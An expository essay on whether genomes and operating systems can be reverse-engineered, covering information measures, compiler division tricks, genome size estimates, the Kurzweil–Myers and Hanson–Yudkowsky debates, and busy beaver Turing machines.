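# Complexity versus understandability: can genomes and operating systems be reverse-engineered?

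## What complexity, understanding and reproduction mean

Reverse engineering means trying to determine how a finished system works by studying it without its design documents. Programmers do it to software whose authors have left or will not share their code. Biologists do something similar when they try to find out what a stretch of DNA contributes to an organism.

An operating system, the program that manages a computer's hardware and runs its other programs, fits on a small disk. So does a human genome, the complete DNA of a person. The computer scientist Lemire (2016) notes that companies will sequence your genome and send it to you on a USB key. Anyone with the disk can copy either one in minutes, but explaining how it works is much harder. Biologists can predict the effects of only some changes to a genome, and Lemire thinks computers long ago passed the stage at which one person could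 fully understand a whole machine.

The question of whether genomes and operating systems can be reverse-engineered conflates complexity with understandability. Complexity here means the amount of information needed to specify a system. Understandability depends on how much effort an investigator needs to explain the system well enough to predict the effect of changes to it. A system that takes little information to specify may still be hard to understand.

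### Programs and genomes

A programmer writes source code, which is text with names, comments and a visible structure. A processor cannot execute that text, so a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, a long string of numbers that encode elementary operations (such as adding two values or jumping to another instruction) and the data they work on.

Compilation discards much of the information in source code. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to recover source code with language models, lists meaningful variable names, custom data structures and the programmer's arrangement of loops and branches among the losses. Compilers also change the program to make it faster, for instance by deleting code that can never affect the result. Many different source texts can compile to the same binary, so no one can tell from the binary alone which one the programmer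 wrote. Decompilation therefore aims to turn a binary into readable source code that is equivalent to the original.

A genome is also a long string, built from four chemical units that biologists write as A, C, G and T. A gene is a stretch of the genome that a cell uses to make a working product, most often a protein. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape. Proteins perform most of a cell's functions, such as speeding up reactions, carrying oxygen and holding the cell together. Some attach to DNA and switch genes on or off. The regulatory network is the map of which genes switch which others.

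That switching lets one genome serve a whole body. The essay *DNA seen through the eyes of a coder* points out that a liver cell carries the genes for a skin cell's work but generally cannot do that work. It compares this with the Linux operating system, which detects its processor at start-up and disables the parts of its own binary that do not apply.

A binary needs a processor to do anything, and a genome needs a living cell. "Interpreter" here means whatever turns a code into behaviour.

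### Copying, rebuilding and explaining

Copying is the easiest of the three tasks to define. A copy succeeds if it matches the original symbol for symbol, and a machine can check that without any information about what the symbols do. Copying doesn't require that information either, whether a computer is copying a file or a dividing cell is copying its DNA.

Rebuilding a system means making a new one that behaves the same, and success depends on how that is tested. The strictest test for software requires source code that compiles to exactly the bytes of the original binary. A looser test requires only the same outputs on some set of inputs, so the two programs may differ on inputs nobody tried. Rebuilding often teaches the rebuilder something, but a person could translate a binary into another programming language one instruction at a time and get a working program without knowing what it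 was for. Copying and rebuilding both count as reproduction, since either can succeed whether or not anyone can explain the result.

Strictly speaking, reverse engineering aims to explain a system. A 1990 taxonomy, reproduced in the IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering's *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology*, says its goals are to identify a system's components and their relations, and to represent the system in another form or at a higher level of abstraction. The *Reverse engineering* page of IEEE, the engineers' association, adds that the aim is to understand the artifact, not to copy it.

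In *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding*, Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster (1993) say that a person understands a program when they can relate its structures to human concepts about the world. A companion article, *Program Understanding and the Concept Assignment Problem*, gives the example of a program that "reserves an airline seat". Someone could recite the code that requests a seat, checks whether it is free and marks it as taken, without recognizing that it reserves an airline seat. The code contains only symbols, and the reader has to connect them to flights and passengers.

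This is a good account of what an explanation of a program looks like, but it offers no obvious way to tell a true explanation from a plausible story. Philosophers of science have a more testable criterion. Woodward (1997) argues that explanatory relations in principle support interventions, so if A explains B, a suitable change to A would change B. Hitchcock and Woodward describe this as the ability to answer questions about what would have happened had things been different. Others can therefore test an investigator's claim to understand a system by asking for a prediction about a change that nobody has made yet, then making the change and checking the result.

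A correct record of a system's inputs and outputs is not enough to understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the case of a randomised trial which establishes that a drug brings about recovery but leaves its mechanism of action obscure. Philosophers disagree about how much more an explanation needs. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a mathematical account of the nerve impulse, gave a role to channels that open and close in the cell membrane but did not specify the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. The philosopher Carl Craver therefore calls it a mere sketch of a mechanism, while his critics answer that leaving out detail can make an explanation better. This dispute matters less if the standard for understanding is the ability to predict the effects of changes. The model lets its user predict the effects of some changes,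 such as to the concentration of ions outside the cell, but not of others, such as to the structure of a channel. An investigator can understand a system in some respects and not others, so it is more useful to ask which changes they can predict the effects of than whether they understand the system.

Having the source code does not guarantee much range either. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur 1985) describes a group of programmers who set out to extend another group's compiler. They had the annotated program text, the full documentation and every reason to do well. Several of their main proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and added patches that would have ruined the design. The compiler's original programmers saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives.

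Naur concluded that the "theory" in the programmers' heads is what matters. Whoever has it can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with, why each part of the program is as it is, and how best to change it to meet a new demand. Naur calls a program dead once the last people with its theory leave, although it may keep producing useful results for years. He says that nobody can re-establish the theory from the documentation alone. His evidence is a few cases from his own and colleagues' experience, and he softens the claim almost immediately by warning that a revival would be costly and might produce a different theory from the original programmers' own. The softer claim is easier to believe, and it also suggests that an investigator might learn to predict a program's behaviour very well without ever thinking about it as those programmers did.

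### Measuring information

Kolmogorov complexity is the standard measure of how much information an object contains. Hutter's *Algorithmic complexity* defines it as the length of the shortest program that outputs the object on a fixed reference computer. The length varies somewhat with the choice of computer.

A list of a million 7s has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity, because the instruction "print 7 a million times" produces the whole list. A million digits rolled on a fair ten-sided die almost certainly follow no rule that a program could exploit, so the shortest program that produces them has to contain the list itself in some form. At about 3.3 bits per digit, the list takes up roughly 415 kilobytes.

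The die rolls are more complex than the sevens, but they are not hard to understand in the sense that matters here, because changing the five-hundredth digit affects no other digit. The first million digits of pi show the opposite mismatch. A short program prints them all, yet they look as patternless as the die rolls. Someone who met them unlabelled would have to find that program, or at least recognise the number, before they could say what came next. In *Understanding observed complex systems*, Edmonds separates two problems along this line: finding processes that turn simple parts into complex outcomes, and finding which process lies behind an outcome already in hand. He calls the second the hard complexity problem.

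### Division by ten

A single line of code is enough to show behaviour and information surviving while the purpose drops out of sight. Let x be an unsigned 32-bit number, which means a whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295, and let the source code contain the expression

x / 10

with the fraction discarded, as is usual for whole numbers. A reader needs no training to see what this does. Compilers commonly turn it into two steps:

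1. Multiply x by 3435973837.
2. Shift the result right by 35 bits.

Shifting a binary number right by 35 bits drops its last 35 binary digits. This divides the number by 2³⁵, or 34,359,738,368, and discards the fraction. With x = 123, the multiplication gives 422,624,781,951, and the shift reduces that to 12, the correct answer.

The detour saves time. In *Division by Invariant Integers using Multiplication* (1994), Granlund and Montgomery worked out the general method when Intel's Pentium processor needed about 10 clock cycles to multiply and 46 to divide. Mitsunari and Hoshino report in *Optimization of 32-bit Unsigned Division by Constants on 64-bit Targets* (2026) that the major compilers, including GCC, Clang and Microsoft's, have adopted the method.

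The trick works because 3435973837 divided by 2³⁵ is very slightly more than one tenth. Ten times the multiplier is 2³⁵ + 2, so

3435973837 · x / 2³⁵ = x/10 + x/(5 · 2³⁵).

The last term is the error, which is always below 1/40 because x is below 2³². The fractional part of x/10 is at most 9/10, so adding the error can never bring the result up to the next whole number. The two steps therefore agree with true division for every x the program can receive.

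So the behaviour is unchanged, and the information content has hardly changed, because a short rule generates the strange constant from the number 10. But the reader can no longer see that the operation is a division by ten, which matters as soon as somebody wants to alter the program. Lowering the multiplier by one, to 3435973836, still gives 12 for 123. The answer is correct for every x except the positive multiples of ten, where it is one too low, so 10 divided by 10 gives 0. An investigator who knows that the code divides by ten can work this out on paper. One who sees a multiplication by an arbitrary-looking number has to find the error by chance, and nine random tests in ten will not reveal it.

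Or suppose the program should divide by 7 instead, which changes one number in the source code. In the binary, the multiplier given by Granlund and Montgomery's method is (2³⁵ + 3)/7, which is too large for 32 bits, so compilers have added a subtraction, an addition and another shift. Mitsunari and Hoshino found that about 23% of divisors have the same problem. Their method for 64-bit processors uses one multiplication by a different constant instead. Clang's developers have already accepted it, so the same line of source code can now compile to quite different instructions depending on the compiler's version.

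A specialist would soon work this out, and anyone who has met 3435973837 before will recognise it at sight. Understandability therefore depends on who is looking and what they already know, which is one reason to define it by an investigator's effort. But recognising the division by ten doesn't explain what the code is for. *Multiplying our way out of division* (Godbolt, 2025) analyses an example in which the division sits in a loop that turns a number into decimal text by repeatedly taking off the last digit and dividing by ten. An investigator has to infer the division from the multiplication, and the printing of digits from the division, and none of these levels is labelled in the binary.

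### Where the comparison is loose

Every compiled program that a person wrote began with source code, an author and at least a rough idea of what it should do. In principle, someone could find the original line and confirm that the mysterious multiplication was x / 10. A genome never had source code, an author or a specification, so biologists have no original text or designer's intention to check their answers against. When they speak of what a gene is for, they usually mean an effect that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and some stretches of DNA may have no such effect.

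*Can a biologist fix a smartphone?* cautions against reading too much engineering into biology, because living things carry the constraints of their evolutionary history and are not optimal designs, so we should not expect a genome to look like the work of a sensible engineer. Lemire also notes that people build computers from the bottom up, using parts they chose, whereas biologists start with the whole organism and work down.

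Genomes and operating systems also differ in what interprets them. The program a processor runs plays no part in building it, whereas a cell builds much of itself from its own genome's products and inherits the rest directly from its parent cell. Some bacteria have two membranes, one inside the other, and according to the essay *Oversimplification when generalizing from DNA*, nothing in their DNA specifies the second one. The proteins their DNA encodes maintain and enlarge an existing membrane, and each daughter cell receives a share of it when the parent divides. A perfect copy of such a bacterium's genome on a disk therefore lacks something that a living bacterium needs.

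## What the size of a genome or a program tells us

A genome on a disk lacks the cell that would read it, but the size of the file still limits how much it can specify. A file of n bits can take at most 2ⁿ forms, so it can settle at most n yes-or-no questions about what an interpreter will build. If a human genome fills a few hundred megabytes, any specific design people inherit through it must fit within that size.

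Several writers on AI have gone further and concluded that the brain must be fairly simple, and that programmers could perhaps match it before long. The ceiling set by the genome's size is hard to argue with. But concluding that a brain would be easy to build requires extra premises about development, learning and the value of short programs, and most of the dispute is about those premises.

### From letters to megabytes

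DNA has four letters, so each letter takes two bits. A letter on one strand fixes its partner on the other, so a pair counts only once. The human genome has about 3.1 billion pairs, which gives

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes.

Most human cells carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, for a total of about 1.55 gigabytes. The second copy adds little information because it differs from the first at roughly one position in a thousand. Leaving aside larger rearrangements, a list of those differences would take about 5 megabytes.

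| Object | Size | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 6.5 kB | The game file |
| *E. coli*, a gut bacterium | 1.25 MB | 5 million base pairs |
| Human genome | 775 MB | One copy |
| Microsoft Word | 2.1 GB | The complete software |

Comparisons like these have circulated on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, with the claim that people can't build a working butterfly because butterflies are too simple, not too complex. A human kidney contains about a million filtering units called nephrons. Engineers can build a machine that does the filtering, but not one that assembles itself from a single cell using instructions that take up less space than a word processor. A short specification can be harder to produce than a long one, but it is less certain that the butterfly has the shorter specification, because the table compares file sizes and not minimum sizes.

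### How much of the genome matters

The figure of 775 megabytes includes every letter of the genome, even those that may have no function. In 2012 ENCODE, a large consortium that catalogues the working parts of the human genome, assigned a biochemical function to about 80% of it. A stretch qualified if, for example, some type of cell copied it into RNA (a working copy of DNA) or a protein attached to it. Estimates based on evolution are much lower, at roughly 8 to 15%. Biologists obtain them by comparing related genomes and looking for stretches that have changed unusually slowly, which suggests that natural selection kept removing the changes. Of the 775 megabytes, ENCODE's estimate leaves 620 and the evolutionary estimates leave 62 to 116.

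The two methods largely measure different things. A protein can attach to a stretch of DNA by accident, without any benefit. Some DNA may also be useful only as a spacer. A commenter on *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* proposed asking whether a random sequence of the same length would work just as well, a test that suits the argument from size. If it would, the stretch adds only the few bits needed to specify "put a million arbitrary letters here", however useful it is. By that test, the low estimates are more accurate.

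Experiments on mice support the same conclusion. Researchers deleted long stretches of noncoding DNA, which does not encode proteins, and saw no effect on the animals. According to another comment on the same transcript, they found two differences in gene activity across more than a hundred tests, when chance alone would produce about five at the usual threshold. But laboratory mice are sheltered, so a small disadvantage could go unnoticed. Comparisons between species can also miss functional DNA. One noncoding stretch changed almost beyond recognition between zebrafish and humans, yet the human version still rescues zebrafish that lack their own.

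There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the high figure. Suppose a parent produces T offspring and copying alters each letter that matters with probability μ. If L letters matter, the expected number of unaltered offspring is

T(1 − μ)ᴸ.

When a genome leaves fewer than one error-free copy on average, intact copies tend to die out, so its length L can be at most about (ln T)/μ, where T is the number of offspring and μ is the error rate per letter. With ten offspring and an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 230 letters, and doubling that limit would require a hundred offspring.

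A human child carries about 70 new mutations. If 80% of the genome's letters mattered, about 56 of those mutations would fall on letters that matter, and a couple would need around 10²⁴ children to expect one without any such damage. This model is obviously too harsh, since even at 10% a couple would need about 1,100 children. Many changes to functional DNA do little harm, and selection can work without a flawless child. Still, the model needs far less adjustment to make the 10% figure plausible than the 80% one.

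Letters that don't matter do not count towards L, which is why genomes can grow so large. An onion has about 16 billion base pairs, five times as many as a human, and the marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as many as a human. Old measurements put some amoebae far higher still, but biologists doubt those numbers. Much of the excess in large genomes comes from transposable elements, sequences that cells copy and insert elsewhere in the genome, sometimes repeatedly. Some lineages have also duplicated their whole genome. An extra letter barely harms a cell, and in a small population selection is too weak compared with chance to remove such slightly harmful additions. The total size of a genome is therefore a valid upper limit on its information, but a poor way to rank organisms by complexity.

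### Kurzweil's million lines

In 2010 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used the genome to estimate how much code a simulated brain would need. The biologist P. Z. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, quotes a press report of the calculation:

1. Three billion base pairs make six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes.
2. Removing repetition and compressing the rest without loss leaves about 50 million bytes.
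3. About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
4. That is equivalent to about a million lines of code.

The second step is doubtful as stated. Specialised programs compress human DNA only to about 1.6 bits per letter, or about 620 megabytes, because copies of a repeated sequence have mutated separately for millions of years and no longer match. Fifty megabytes makes more sense as a rough estimate of the DNA that matters, which comes to 62 megabytes using the 8% figure. Kurzweil also gives a different number in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, where he puts the useful content of the whole genome at 23 million bytes. These differences would matter little to him, since he wanted an order of magnitude.

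Myers rejected the premise that the genome encodes the brain's design. He wrote that it contains molecular tools and conditional switches, and that a brain develops as huge numbers of cells respond to each other and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein made of a chain of 184 amino acids. He estimated that Kurzweil's method would compress it to 12 bytes. But nobody could have worked out its role from its sequence. RHEB activates one protein complex and inhibits another, and biologists had to discover such effects by altering one protein and measuring what happened to others.

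The 12-byte figure is unfair to Kurzweil. Three DNA letters encode each amino acid, so the coding sequence for RHEB takes 138 bytes, and the large savings from compression must come from repeated or useless DNA rather than from genes. But the example works with either number because it concerns understandability, and a short sequence can have effects that take years of experiments to trace. Myers also complained that nobody could compute how a protein folds from its sequence. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved this problem in 2020, but knowing a protein's shape is far from knowing everything it does in a living cell.

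Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He had cited the genome to argue against people who expected a brain to need trillions of lines of code. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes a careful version of his claim, that the genome limits how much information the brain contains before it interacts with its environment. The paper rejects even this version as a misunderstanding of how brains develop.

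In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), Myers objected that a seed can start a process to which later interactions keep adding information. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and announces how little information it takes to create operating systems, games and Microsoft Word. The comparison suits an adult brain, because programmers load software from outside much as a person takes in experience. But it does not weaken the careful version of Kurzweil's claim. For that, Myers would need to show that an embryo's cells can add design that came from neither the genome nor their surroundings.

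### Ten insights or a thousand

The argument came up again in June 2011, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. According to Hanson's *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the motion was that the first movers in an "intelligence explosion" would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems improve themselves. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it.

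In the full transcript of Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky starts from 750 megabytes of DNA, at least 90% of it junk, and about thirty thousand genes for the entire body (current counts are nearer twenty thousand). He concludes that the brain is not very complicated compared with Microsoft's Windows Vista operating system, and adds that it is a shock for something so simple to be so powerful and so hard to understand. He also guesses that building a mind would take about ten more major insights. He based that guess on what a large encyclopedia of cognitive science seemed to explain and what it left open, rather than on the size of the genome, and he admitted that it was intuitive.

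A transcription error confused the discussion that followed. In the partial transcript, Yudkowsky appears to say that the brain probably involves a thousand deep insights. In the full transcript, he says that we *can't* say this, which fits his next remarks. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, a post criticising him, quotes the faulty version and objects to an inference he hadn't made, that something so small and powerful must contain many deep insights.

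The objection is still useful because other people might make the argument it answers. The post imagines programmers told to shrink Windows. They would reuse code and find tricks specific to their situation, but they wouldn't learn how to build a much more powerful operating system. Brains also contain a lot of specialised machinery. Damage to Broca's area leaves people struggling to produce speech, while damage to Wernicke's area can leave them speaking fluent nonsense. Each area probably has wiring specific to its job, and that wiring may need to be complicated even if the job feels effortless.

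The STEPS project, at the Viewpoints Research Institute in California, tried to fit personal computing into about 20,000 lines of code, or one 400-page book. This was meant to include roughly what Windows, Office, a web browser and an email program do, along with the compilers. One graphics system drew everything from letters to windows, so rotating a window and its contents took two extra lines. Adding a programming language typically took one or two hundred lines. General ideas kept the code short and made the system easier to change. But a program can also be small because it uses many unrelated tricks, and nobody can tell from the file size which is the case.

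Hanson objected more fundamentally that a mind's power comes mostly from its content, meaning the things it knows and the routines and strategies it has picked up, rather than from its architecture. He compared a mind to New York, whose strength comes from its people and the specific things they do. A better-planned city in the desert would attract few of them. If he was right, a limit on the genome's size constrains only the smaller part of what makes an adult mind capable. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as people but do no science, so a modest change in architecture can determine how much content a mind can gather.

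### What the interpreter contributes

All these comparisons measure the size of a code without counting whatever runs it. Kolmogorov complexity depends on a reference machine, so building part of a program into the machine can make the program shorter. If an operating system had Tetris built in and started it whenever someone opened an empty file, the game would take up zero bytes. A processor could likewise have a single instruction that runs Windows Vista.

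The cheat moves the information into the machine, and there is a limit to how much this can distort an honest comparison. If K_A(x) and K_B(x) are the shortest program lengths for an object x on machines A and B, then

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where c is the length of a program that makes A imitate B. The constant doesn't depend on x, so it matters a great deal for small objects and hardly at all for large ones. A processor just good enough for a bare version of Tetris might need one or two thousand logic gates, and a description of its circuit perhaps 10 kilobytes. That is more than the game itself. Next to Word's 2.1 gigabytes, it is nothing.

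For a genome, the interpreter is a cell, and nobody has measured how many bytes of information a cell contributes. In the discussion under *Oversimplification when generalizing from DNA*, a cell biologist argues that the number must be large. A whole yeast genome placed in a human cell would make practically no protein, because the human machinery does not recognise yeast's signals for switching genes on. Cells also inherit internal compartments that, like the second membrane of some bacteria, never form from scratch.

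Another participant asks what it would take to simulate a cell on a computer. The laws of physics are short to write down, and a rough outline of the cell with the approximate concentration of each kind of molecule would probably be enough, because a working cell doesn't depend on the exact position of every molecule. Most of the remaining description would be the DNA sequence. The biologist answers that the cell's fibres, barriers, uneven distributions and other fine internal structure also matter, but cannot say how many bits it would take to describe them.

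The biologist also gives some evidence for the other side. When Craig Venter's team put a synthetic genome into a bacterium of a related species, the host's proteins ran it. After a few dozen generations, growth had diluted those proteins away, and new ones made from the synthetic genome had replaced them. The genome needed the host's machinery to start, but it also encodes most of that machinery. This suggests that the interpreter adds less independent information than its physical intricacy implies. One guess on LessWrong is that the constant is no more than 1 to 10 megabytes, which would hardly change the human figure.

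### Why unfolding a seed differs from learning

Development turns a fertilised egg into a body with trillions of cells, but it does not supply design information missing from the genome. The video game Minecraft illustrates why. It generates an entire landscape from one number, called the seed, and the landscape looks far richer than the number. Suppose a player wants a particular useful arrangement of blocks at a particular spot, and specifying that arrangement takes 100 bits. Each seed has about one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of producing it, so the player would have to search roughly 2¹⁰⁰ seeds, and writing down the winning seed would take about 100 bits. The generator spreads the information out and makes it hard to recognise, but the player still has to supply all of it by choosing the seed.

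Protein folding works the same way. It is difficult to compute, but random DNA yields random proteins, which fold into useless shapes. A protein that does a specific job owes that specificity to the selection of its DNA over many generations. Chance events during development do add information, because describing one particular body takes more bits than describing its genome, but the added information is noise rather than design. Identical twins have very similar faces, which suggests that noise contributes little to a face.

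Learning is different because it lets in information from outside. Suppose a training program p turns data D into a trained network W. In Kolmogorov's terms,

K(W) ≤ length of p + K(D) + a constant.

The program p can be tiny and D enormous, so W may hold far more information than p. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, for example, uses about 600 lines of Python and a much larger software library to train a small language model with 124 million adjustable numbers, or weights. At four bytes each, the weights take up about 500 megabytes, and nearly everything useful in them comes from the training text. Language models therefore give some support to both men in the 2011 debate. Their architecture takes few lines to write down, as Yudkowsky would have hoped, but they also need an immense amount of content that people had already written.

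How much of a brain has to come from outside the genome? Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares the genome with the brain's wiring. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10³ connections per neuron. Picking the target of one connection from 10¹¹ candidates takes about 37 bits, so the complete list would take

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, even if every letter described wiring. The genome must therefore encode rules for wiring instead of the connections themselves, and Zador calls this compression the genomic bottleneck. A short rule can specify the wiring of a vast number of cells. For example, "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a simple grid of any size.

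The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Nine bits are enough to identify the target of each connection, so the full list would fit in about 8 kilobytes, while the genome holds some 25 megabytes. Within an inbred strain, the wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next.

Instructions for quite specific behaviour can evidently pass through the genomic bottleneck, so Zador does not conclude that larger brains depend mostly on experience. Spiders hunt from birth, and a colt walks within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows with different tunnels, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador suspects that the bottleneck may even help, by favouring wiring rules that work in many situations. As part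 of his case, he cites the lungfish, whose much larger genome shows that the human one did not have to stay this small.

His article also includes a short wiring rule that is hard to classify as either unfolding or learning. The rule is to find the network that plays Go best, given the rules of the game. A program can pursue this goal by playing against itself, without any outside data. By Kolmogorov's measure, the resulting player is barely more complex than the rules, the training program and any random numbers it used, combined. Training adds computation, which in practice may require the most resources.

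### File size and minimum size

The size of a program's file shows only that some program of that length does the job; a shorter one might do it too. Word once came on about ten floppy disks, and programmers had little reason to keep it small after storage became cheap. The game *.kkrieger* fits varied levels, several weapons and enemies, detailed textures and a full soundtrack into under 100 kilobytes, while an ordinary version might take up a gigabyte. It stores short procedures that generate the scenery and sounds when the game starts, though it also relies on Windows for some of what it needs.

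Commenters on the neuroscience post asked how small Windows Vista could be made. One supposed that aggressive compression might cut it to a third of its size or less, which would leave the comparison with the genome roughly intact, but that nobody could ever fit it on a 360-kilobyte floppy disk. He then reconsidered, because with unlimited cleverness and running time, a floppy can hold some astonishing programs. No method could compress every file the size of Vista onto a floppy, because 360 kilobytes allow only 2²⁹⁴⁹¹²⁰ possible disks, far fewer than the number of possible files that size. Most of those files therefore have no floppy version. But this argument doesn't prove that Vista is one of them, let alone that no other program on a floppy could do what Vista does for its users.

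The claim that a person is simpler than Word therefore compares two upper limits. The minimum size of Word could be a small fraction of 2.1 gigabytes, and no general method exists for finding it. The minimum for a human genome could also be well below 62 megabytes, since evolution leaves clutter too. The sizes support only the weaker claim that Microsoft used more bytes than evolution did, which is as much evidence about cheap storage as about minds.

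### What the ceiling settles and what it leaves open

A ceiling on genetic information is most useful against claims that an organ contains a vast number of separate inherited mechanisms. For example, malnourished animals burn less energy on keeping warm, which appears to depend on an inborn link between particular groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Protein chemistry does not favour that link over countless useless ones, so some DNA has to specify it. With around twenty thousand genes and perhaps a hundred megabytes of DNA that matters, the genome can specify only a limited number of such arrangements. This limit holds however intricate development is, provided that the interpreter itself contributes little. It does not support any stricter conclusion, because Kurzweil's 25 million bytes would still allow a million lines of code, with no guarantee that any two of them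 follow the same principle.

We can infer very little from the ceiling on file size about how long the design takes to find. Twenty-five million bytes is 200 million bits, which allows 2²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible programs. Nobody searches that many blindly, so the time needed depends on how good the hints are, which file size doesn't measure. Evolution had poor hints and worked slowly. In the 1960s the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated that our lineage had gained about 0.2 bits per year since the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, or roughly 100 million bits (12.5 megabytes) in total. An engineer with a brain to examine, or a learning program with a library to read, may find the design enormously faster.

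The ceiling also doesn't measure how hard the design would be to understand once somebody had it. As a commenter on the partial transcript points out, one megabyte containing a thousand deep insights would be much harder to comprehend than a petabyte of parts descriptions containing ten. In the debate, Yudkowsky compared building a mind with building a star. We know why a star is hard to build, because we know how much hydrogen someone would have to gather. A mind seems hard to us because we don't know how to start, and until that confusion clears we can't tell how much work it would take.

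## Mathematical limits on understanding a program

A program can be hard to understand even when it is small enough for anyone to read every rule in it. Some programs that fit in six bytes resisted analysis for decades. Theorems about computation also show that no single method can answer questions about every program's behaviour. But these theorems cover all possible programs, including many that nobody would ever write, so they limit our understanding of an operating system or a genome less than they may seem to.

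### The busy beaver problem

A Turing machine is a simplified computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. Its program is a table with a row for each state and, in each row, an entry for each symbol the head can read. The entry for the current state and symbol specifies what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. The machine halts if it reaches a blank entry.

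In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps that a machine with n states can take before halting, if it starts on a tape full of zeros. No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, it would be possible to solve the halting problem by running each machine for S(n) steps, since any machine still running after that would never halt. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem.

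The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The fifth is 47,176,870, and this is the whole program that runs for that long:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, B next | write 1, go left, C next |
| B | write 1, go right, C next | write 1, go right, B next |
| C | write 1, go right, D next | write 0, go left, E next |
| D | write 1, go left, A next | write 1, go left, D next |
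| E | halt | write 0, go left, A next |

There are 21¹⁰ possible tables of this size, about 16.7 trillion, so 44 bits can specify any one of them. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989, and a computer can confirm that it halts by running it. Proving that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting took another 35 years. Allen Brady, who had worked out the value for four states, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever find a proof.

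The proof came in 2024 from the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online group most of whose members had no academic post. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The group left each entry in a table blank until the machine reached it, and ignored machines that differed only in the names of their states. This reduced the 16.7 trillion tables to 181,385,789. A computer could identify the halting machines by running them. For the others, the group wrote programs called deciders. Most deciders look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting one, and that the machine's rules never lead out of. The set can include configurations that the machine never visits, which makes it much easier to find.

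No decider could resolve thirteen of the machines, so each needed an individual proof. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop. Another, Skelet #17, fits in 44 bits, but its computer-checked proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

### How six states lead to number theory

The champion's table is a complete description of the machine, but it gives a reader almost no idea of what the machine is doing. Brubaker, in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, compares such a description to explaining a pocket calculator by listing which transistors switch on. In 1993 the mathematician Pascal Michel found a better one. The machine starts with x = 0 and repeatedly divides x by 3:

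- If the remainder is 0, x becomes (5x + 18)/3.
- If the remainder is 1, x becomes (5x + 22)/3.
- If the remainder is 2, the machine halts.

The values run 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on, and the fifteenth, 12,284, is the first with a remainder of 2. Michel's description reduces 47 million steps to a calculation that fits on an index card. It also suggests that the champion runs so long by luck. If the remainders were random, with 0, 1 and 2 equally likely each time, a sequence would last this long about once in 290 tries.

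With six states, the same kind of arithmetic becomes too hard to predict. In June 2024 an anonymous contributor called mxdys drew attention to a machine now known as Antihydra, whose table takes 56 bits. It stores a number as a row of 1s. In each sweep it removes two 1s from one block and adds three to another, so by the time the first block runs out, the second is about one and a half times as long. What remains of the first block shows whether the number was even or odd. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives an equivalent program, which starts with x = 8 and a counter at 0:

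1. If x is even, add 2 to the counter. If x is odd, subtract 1.
2. Halt if the counter is −1.
3. Replace x with 3x/2, rounded down, and repeat.

Suppose even and odd numbers came up like heads and tails. The chance P(n) of ever reaching −1 from a count of n would then satisfy

P(n) = ½P(n − 1) + ½P(n + 2), which gives P(n) = ((√5 − 1)/2)ⁿ⁺¹.

From a count of 0, the chance of halting is about 62%. But Antihydra begins with three even numbers, which raise its counter, and after 2³⁸ rounds the counter is above 2³⁷. From there, the formula gives a chance of halting below 1 in 10 to the power of 28 billion. Almost nobody doubts that Antihydra runs forever, but this is hard to prove because the sequence is not random, and a coin-flipping argument cannot rule out an unlikely pattern in its digits that would make the program halt.

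A proof would have to constrain the pattern of even and odd values produced by starting with a fixed number and repeatedly multiplying by 3/2 and rounding down. Mathematicians have few tools for this. Mahler's Z-number problem, a long-open question, asks whether any positive number's fractional part stays below one half under repeated multiplication by 3/2. Antihydra also resembles the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd ones with 3x + 1 eventually takes every positive whole number to 1. ProofAtlas, a site for computer-checked mathematics, still listed that conjecture as open in September 2026. Brubaker points out that Antihydra does not encode the conjecture, despite popular claims that it does. The conjecture concerns every positive whole number, while Antihydra involves a single starting number, and solving either problem would not automatically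 settle the other.

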